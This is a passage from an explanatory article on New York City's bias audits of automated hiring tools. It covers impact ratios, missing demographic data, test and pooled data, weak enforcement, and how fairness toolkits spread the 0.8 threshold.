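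In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in 13 audit reports were above 0.8, which gives a more reassuring impression. The two results can both be right because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 independent ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96^20, or 56%. The ratios in a real audit are not independent, but the calculation shows how much the impression depends on whether researchers count ratios or audits. For the same reason, failing every audit with at least one ratio below 0.8 would be harsh on audits with many small groups.

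An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, a small group's ratio can exceed 1 if an auditor leaves that group out of the comparison but still reports its ratio.

Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those with complete records. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, they calculate:

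*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit on a group's selection rate assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them. The upper limit assumes that they all belonged to the group and that the tool selected them. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and 20 more applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, or as high as 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

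By this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Employers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the selection rate for applicants whose group is unknown, which the law does not require.

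The source of an audit's data can make its result nearly meaningless. Three-quarters of the reports used records from real hiring, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the rest. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are unrelated to race and sex, so these audits will tend to find no bias however the tool scores real applicants.

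The law lets auditors pool real records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses. Pooling can give an auditor enough data for a reliable estimate, but the employers may use different cutoffs, and an average across them can hide a large gap at one employer.

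In 86% of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not find the job. Without a version number, they often could not tell whether a ratio had changed from one year to the next because the tool had changed.

Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. One dashboard marked every result green, though it was based entirely on test data. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm with a failing result. The law set no pass mark, so these firms were free to create their own. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws set guidelines for such verdicts. A single ratio threshold would be a poor guideline unless it came with rules about missing data, sample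 size and the cutoff.

### Who publishes, and who checks

Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in their 2024 study and found audits from only 18, fewer than 5%. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring its duty, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

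The published ratios may also be unrepresentative, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law never applied to it. There is no way to tell from the 116 audits how often employers do either.

When Gerchick's team completed their study, they knew of no enforcement action by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the audit rules. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported finding at least 17 potential violations where the department had found one. The number of actual violations may be lower, but the difference is large enough to leave little reason for confidence in the department's reviews.

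The researchers could find 2024 reports to match only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools and so needed no new audit. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, which makes it hard for applicants or researchers to see what changed. A public register run by the city would solve much of this.

### How far the toolkits were responsible

The toolkits probably had little influence on New York's use of the impact ratio in its audits. The four-fifths rule is decades older than the software, and the city's formula follows the Guidelines by dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. AIF360 and Aequitas use other reference groups by default, and the city would probably have done the same if it had copied either toolkit. It also left out the 0.8 threshold that both toolkits suggested.

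The backgrounds of the auditing firms suggest that the threshold reached hiring audits by more than one route. Holistic AI, which publishes an open-source fairness library, and DCI Consulting Group, which advises employers on the federal rules from which the threshold came, each produced about a fifth of the 44 reports. Auditors at either firm could have learned to compare ratios with 0.8 from employment practice, software or both, and nobody seems to have asked them which. The 53% figure doesn't show this either, because the researchers applied the threshold after the auditors had finished.

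There is better evidence that toolkits spread the threshold beyond hiring. The Guidelines don't justify using 0.8 for medical spending or false positive rates, but AIF360 and Aequitas presented it to their users as a reasonable limit. The data scientist who went from Fairlearn to AIF360 is the clearest known example of a toolkit directly supplying the number. Audit-AI came from a company already working in recruitment, so it instead shows employment practice influencing software, which people could then apply outside hiring.
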